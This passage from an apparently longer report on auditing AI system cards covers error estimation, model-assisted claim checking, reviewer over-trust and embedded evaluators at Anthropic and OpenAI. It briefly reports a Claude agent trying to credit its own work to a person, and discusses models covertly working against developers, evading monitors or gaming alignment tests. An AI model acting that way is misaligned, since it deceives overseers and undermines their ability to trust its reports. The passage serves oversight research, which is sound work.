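Together they found 25 different errors, which leaves an estimated five undetected. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently, so shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If there were ten more errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total would be 40, but the three counts would not change and the estimate would still be 30. Omissions are errors of this kind when both reviewers have only the finished text. The estimate can also be too high, for example when one reviewer concentrates on the statistics and the other on the legal wording. Few errors will then appear on both lists, even if the two have found nearly everything.

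### Letting a model check the claims

Vouching hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so an auditor may want to use a model. The model splits the document into separate claims, finds the relevant passage in the records for each, and checks whether the passage supports the claim. A person then examines the claims the model flags.

Tang, Laban and Durrett tested the last of these steps in *MiniCheck* (2024), using claims that people had already checked against source documents. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are probably much better at this.

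Even a good checker raises many false alarms if most of the claims are true. Take a card with 400 claims, 20 of them false, and a checker that is equally accurate on true and false ones:

| Checker's accuracy | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 of 20 | 95 of 380 | 14% |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 38 of 380 | 32% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 19 of 380 | 50% |

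The 95% checker is useful because a person has to examine only 38 claims instead of 400. But if half of the flags are wrong, a tired reviewer may start dismissing them without opening the source. A checker can also be too lenient, as o3 mini was on more than half of the AI Act excerpts described earlier. The auditor should therefore plant errors in the actual card and test the checker on them, since a published benchmark score may not apply to a developer's test logs.

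For tracing, the model has to work in the other direction, listing the facts in the records and looking for each one in the document, much as Toma and colleagues did when they counted how many items remained after a move to a new template. But a developer's records contain far more facts than any card should include. If the model reports thousands of missing details, the auditor may overlook the important ones. The auditor can shorten the list by deciding beforehand what must appear, for instance every result worse than the published one on the same subject, and every incident above a given severity.

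### People who review machine-written drafts

Human review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer starts from a fluent draft and tends to believe it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with management consultants. One task combined a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI answered correctly, compared with 70% and 60% in the two groups that used GPT-4.

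All the consultants had the same spreadsheet and notes, so the AI groups had the information they needed. The model's answer probably led some of them to stop looking. The experiment did not test people reviewing system cards, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that the model did badly. But a reviewer of a real card does not know which passages the model did badly. Better models may make the problem worse, because a reviewer who has found no mistakes in 50 passages will probably read the next one less carefully.

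A reviewer can guard against being swayed by the draft by opening the source first. For a table of results, the reviewer would take the figures from the test log and write down what they show before reading the draft. This takes longer, so it suits the claims that matter most. The company can also record which source the reviewer opened for each claim, since a signature at the end of a 200-page document does not show that anyone checked the numbers against their sources.

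### Records of what a model drafted

A useful drafting record identifies, for each passage, the model and its version, the instructions and source material it received, the changes people made afterwards, and the person who approved the result. An auditor can then tell whether a statement about the model's behaviour came from a table of results or from the model's self-report. The auditor can also see where someone accepted many pages without changes, which may be a reason to check those pages first.

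Such records would also let an auditor measure the error rate of machine-written passages in real cards, which outsiders cannot do now. The auditor would draw separate random samples, say 59 claims from passages a model drafted and 59 from passages a person wrote. Six errors in the first sample and two in the second would suggest a difference, but chance could easily produce such a gap in samples this small. The company might also give models the easier passages to write, so a fair comparison would need passages of similar difficulty.

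The drafting software should automatically record who wrote what, because employees who have to remember it afterwards will make mistakes. Agents should not have permission to edit this record, since at least one Claude agent has tried to credit its own work to a person.

### Required contents, other versions and repeated tests

An auditor can find some omissions without internal records by checking the document against a list of what it must contain. For a high-risk system, the auditor can go through Annex IV point by point and mark each item as present and supported, present without support, or absent. This check finds missing subjects but can easily overlook a missing fact. For example, the invented card would pass an item such as "results of misuse tests" by reporting only run A.

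A list can also include events that should trigger an update. In Paul and Nandy's scheme, a change in the system's outputs or in the texts it draws on can lead to new robustness tests within four hours, and more serious signals can lead to a manual review within 48 hours. An auditor can find outdated documentation by comparing its dates with the log of these events.

Comparing documents can expose contradictions and unannounced changes. The auditor might compare a card's summary with its body, or look for tests that are in the previous card but missing from the current one. The auditor might also compare files for different customers, since identical conclusions can be a sign of copying. The most revealing comparison is between a published report and the internal version, if the auditor has both.

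METR had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

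The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But readers did not learn how close that estimate was to the limit or how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor who vouched the public sentence against the best estimate would have found nothing wrong, and would have discovered the omission only by tracing the statement about uncertainty forward.

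Finally, an auditor can rerun the tests that matter most to the conclusion, plus a few others chosen at random. If a model refuses 98% of 500 requests, chance will usually change the result of a second run by less than about 1.7 percentage points. A result of 94% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the next step is to compare the settings of the two runs. The auditor should also read some of the answers, because a faulty scoring program will produce the same wrong number both times.

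EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises a talk in which Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that repeating a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). She also said that a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one. An auditor who reruns an agent test with different tools may therefore be testing a different system.

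### The access each procedure needs

| Procedure | What it can find | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing published versions | Contradictions, tests that have disappeared | Published documents only |
| Checking required contents | Missing subjects | The document and an agreed list |
| Vouching | False, outdated and wrongly attributed statements | The records behind the chosen claims |
| Tracing | Omitted results and incidents | Complete lists of tests and incidents, and freedom to search |
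| Repeating tests | Results that do not hold up | The model version, questions, settings and scoring program |

A developer can support vouching by handing over the records an auditor asks for. Tracing needs more trust, because the auditor does not know in advance what to ask for. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows the limits of narrower access. The reviewers, all contributors to METR's published reviews, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its reasoning but could not search the company's records for results it had left out. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions.

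### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and its aim as closing the gap between Anthropic's understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks.

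Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, as EconoTimes points out, so the company still controls much of the evidence that readers see.

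In the first large assessment, on 5 November, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models, so they did not repeat any of the company's tests on them.

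Liam Byrne, chair of a UK parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted report, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

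Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's conclusions any more than they could check Anthropic's. They can rely on METR's independence and on its right to reveal where evidence is missing, but they have to trust its judgement. Two measures could partly remedy this: a second evaluator with the same access could reach its own conclusion, and reviewers could assess the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much they covered and whether the stated reasons were sound.

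### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations. The table is based on the organisations' announcements and on OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
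| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run, including failures its own monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

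METR's assignment is the closest to tracing because it includes a search for unrecorded failures. Transluce will examine the tests behind OpenAI's claims and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit because its main readers are the people whose work it examines.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that limit what Transluce can publish. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so if the most serious problem is in the internal-only model, the committee will learn about it but the public will not.

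Apollo Research also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example by finding a record. This could delay or prevent the reporting of an omitted test, which auditors often first hear about in conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Findings also cannot be redacted just because they are unfavourable.

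In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessments' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

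The lack of Slack access hampers tracing. The Claude models that reviewed Anthropic's system cards could read many of the company's internal discussions, and most of the omissions they reported came from those discussions. Researchers at Nightingale think the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, the absence of a bad finding in Apollo's reports should not reassure anyone.

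### Proposals for auditing standards

The proposals so far deal mostly with the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no shares in the company. It has also set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators. Good conditions are necessary, but two evaluators with the same access might still check very different things. A standard for the work itself would have to specify, for example, how many claims to sample and which records to trace from.

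Europe already has a framework for continuous audits, ETSI TS 104 008. Paul and Nandy note that it is not one of the Act's harmonised standards and does not define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment.

Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. If it has, an auditor could confirm every number in a model card without learning whether the model is safe.

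Cotra's is a good objection to certifying a conclusion such as "the risk is very low", but it applies much less to factual claims. An auditor does not need a mature science of AI risk to establish that the model refused 490 of 500 requests, or that the company left out a run with 340 refusals. Developers could make such claims easier to check now by publishing a numbered list of their main claims, each with the record that supports it, and a list of all the tests they ran, including those with confidential results. The objection would still limit what the audit proves, so the auditor's report should separate the facts the auditor has checked from the judgement of risk.

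### What a model's own answer can be used for

An auditing standard would also need a rule for self-reports. They can have several uses, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

1. **A lead.** The model mentions a fault and the auditor looks into it. The answer does not have to be reliable, because a false lead costs only time.
2. **A guide to records.** An agent lists the tests it ran and the files it changed. The auditor opens those files, then checks the automatic log for others that the agent did not list.
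3. **A prediction to test.** The model says which change to its input would have altered its decision. The auditor makes that change, and the result of the test becomes the evidence.
4. **Supporting evidence.** The answer adds some weight to other findings. The auditor needs to know how often this version of the model answers this kind of question correctly, and how often it reports a fault that isn't there.
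5. **Sufficient evidence for a conclusion.** The answer would have to be reliable enough to stand alone, even when the developer had a reason to train the model to give it.

An auditor can use any model's answers in the first three ways. The fourth is possible for narrow questions on which researchers have tested the model, such as the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues planted. No experiment described here justifies the fifth for a model's goals or for the absence of a fault. The auditing games showed that admissions deserve more weight than denials, so an auditor should follow up an admission and continue the planned tests after a denial.
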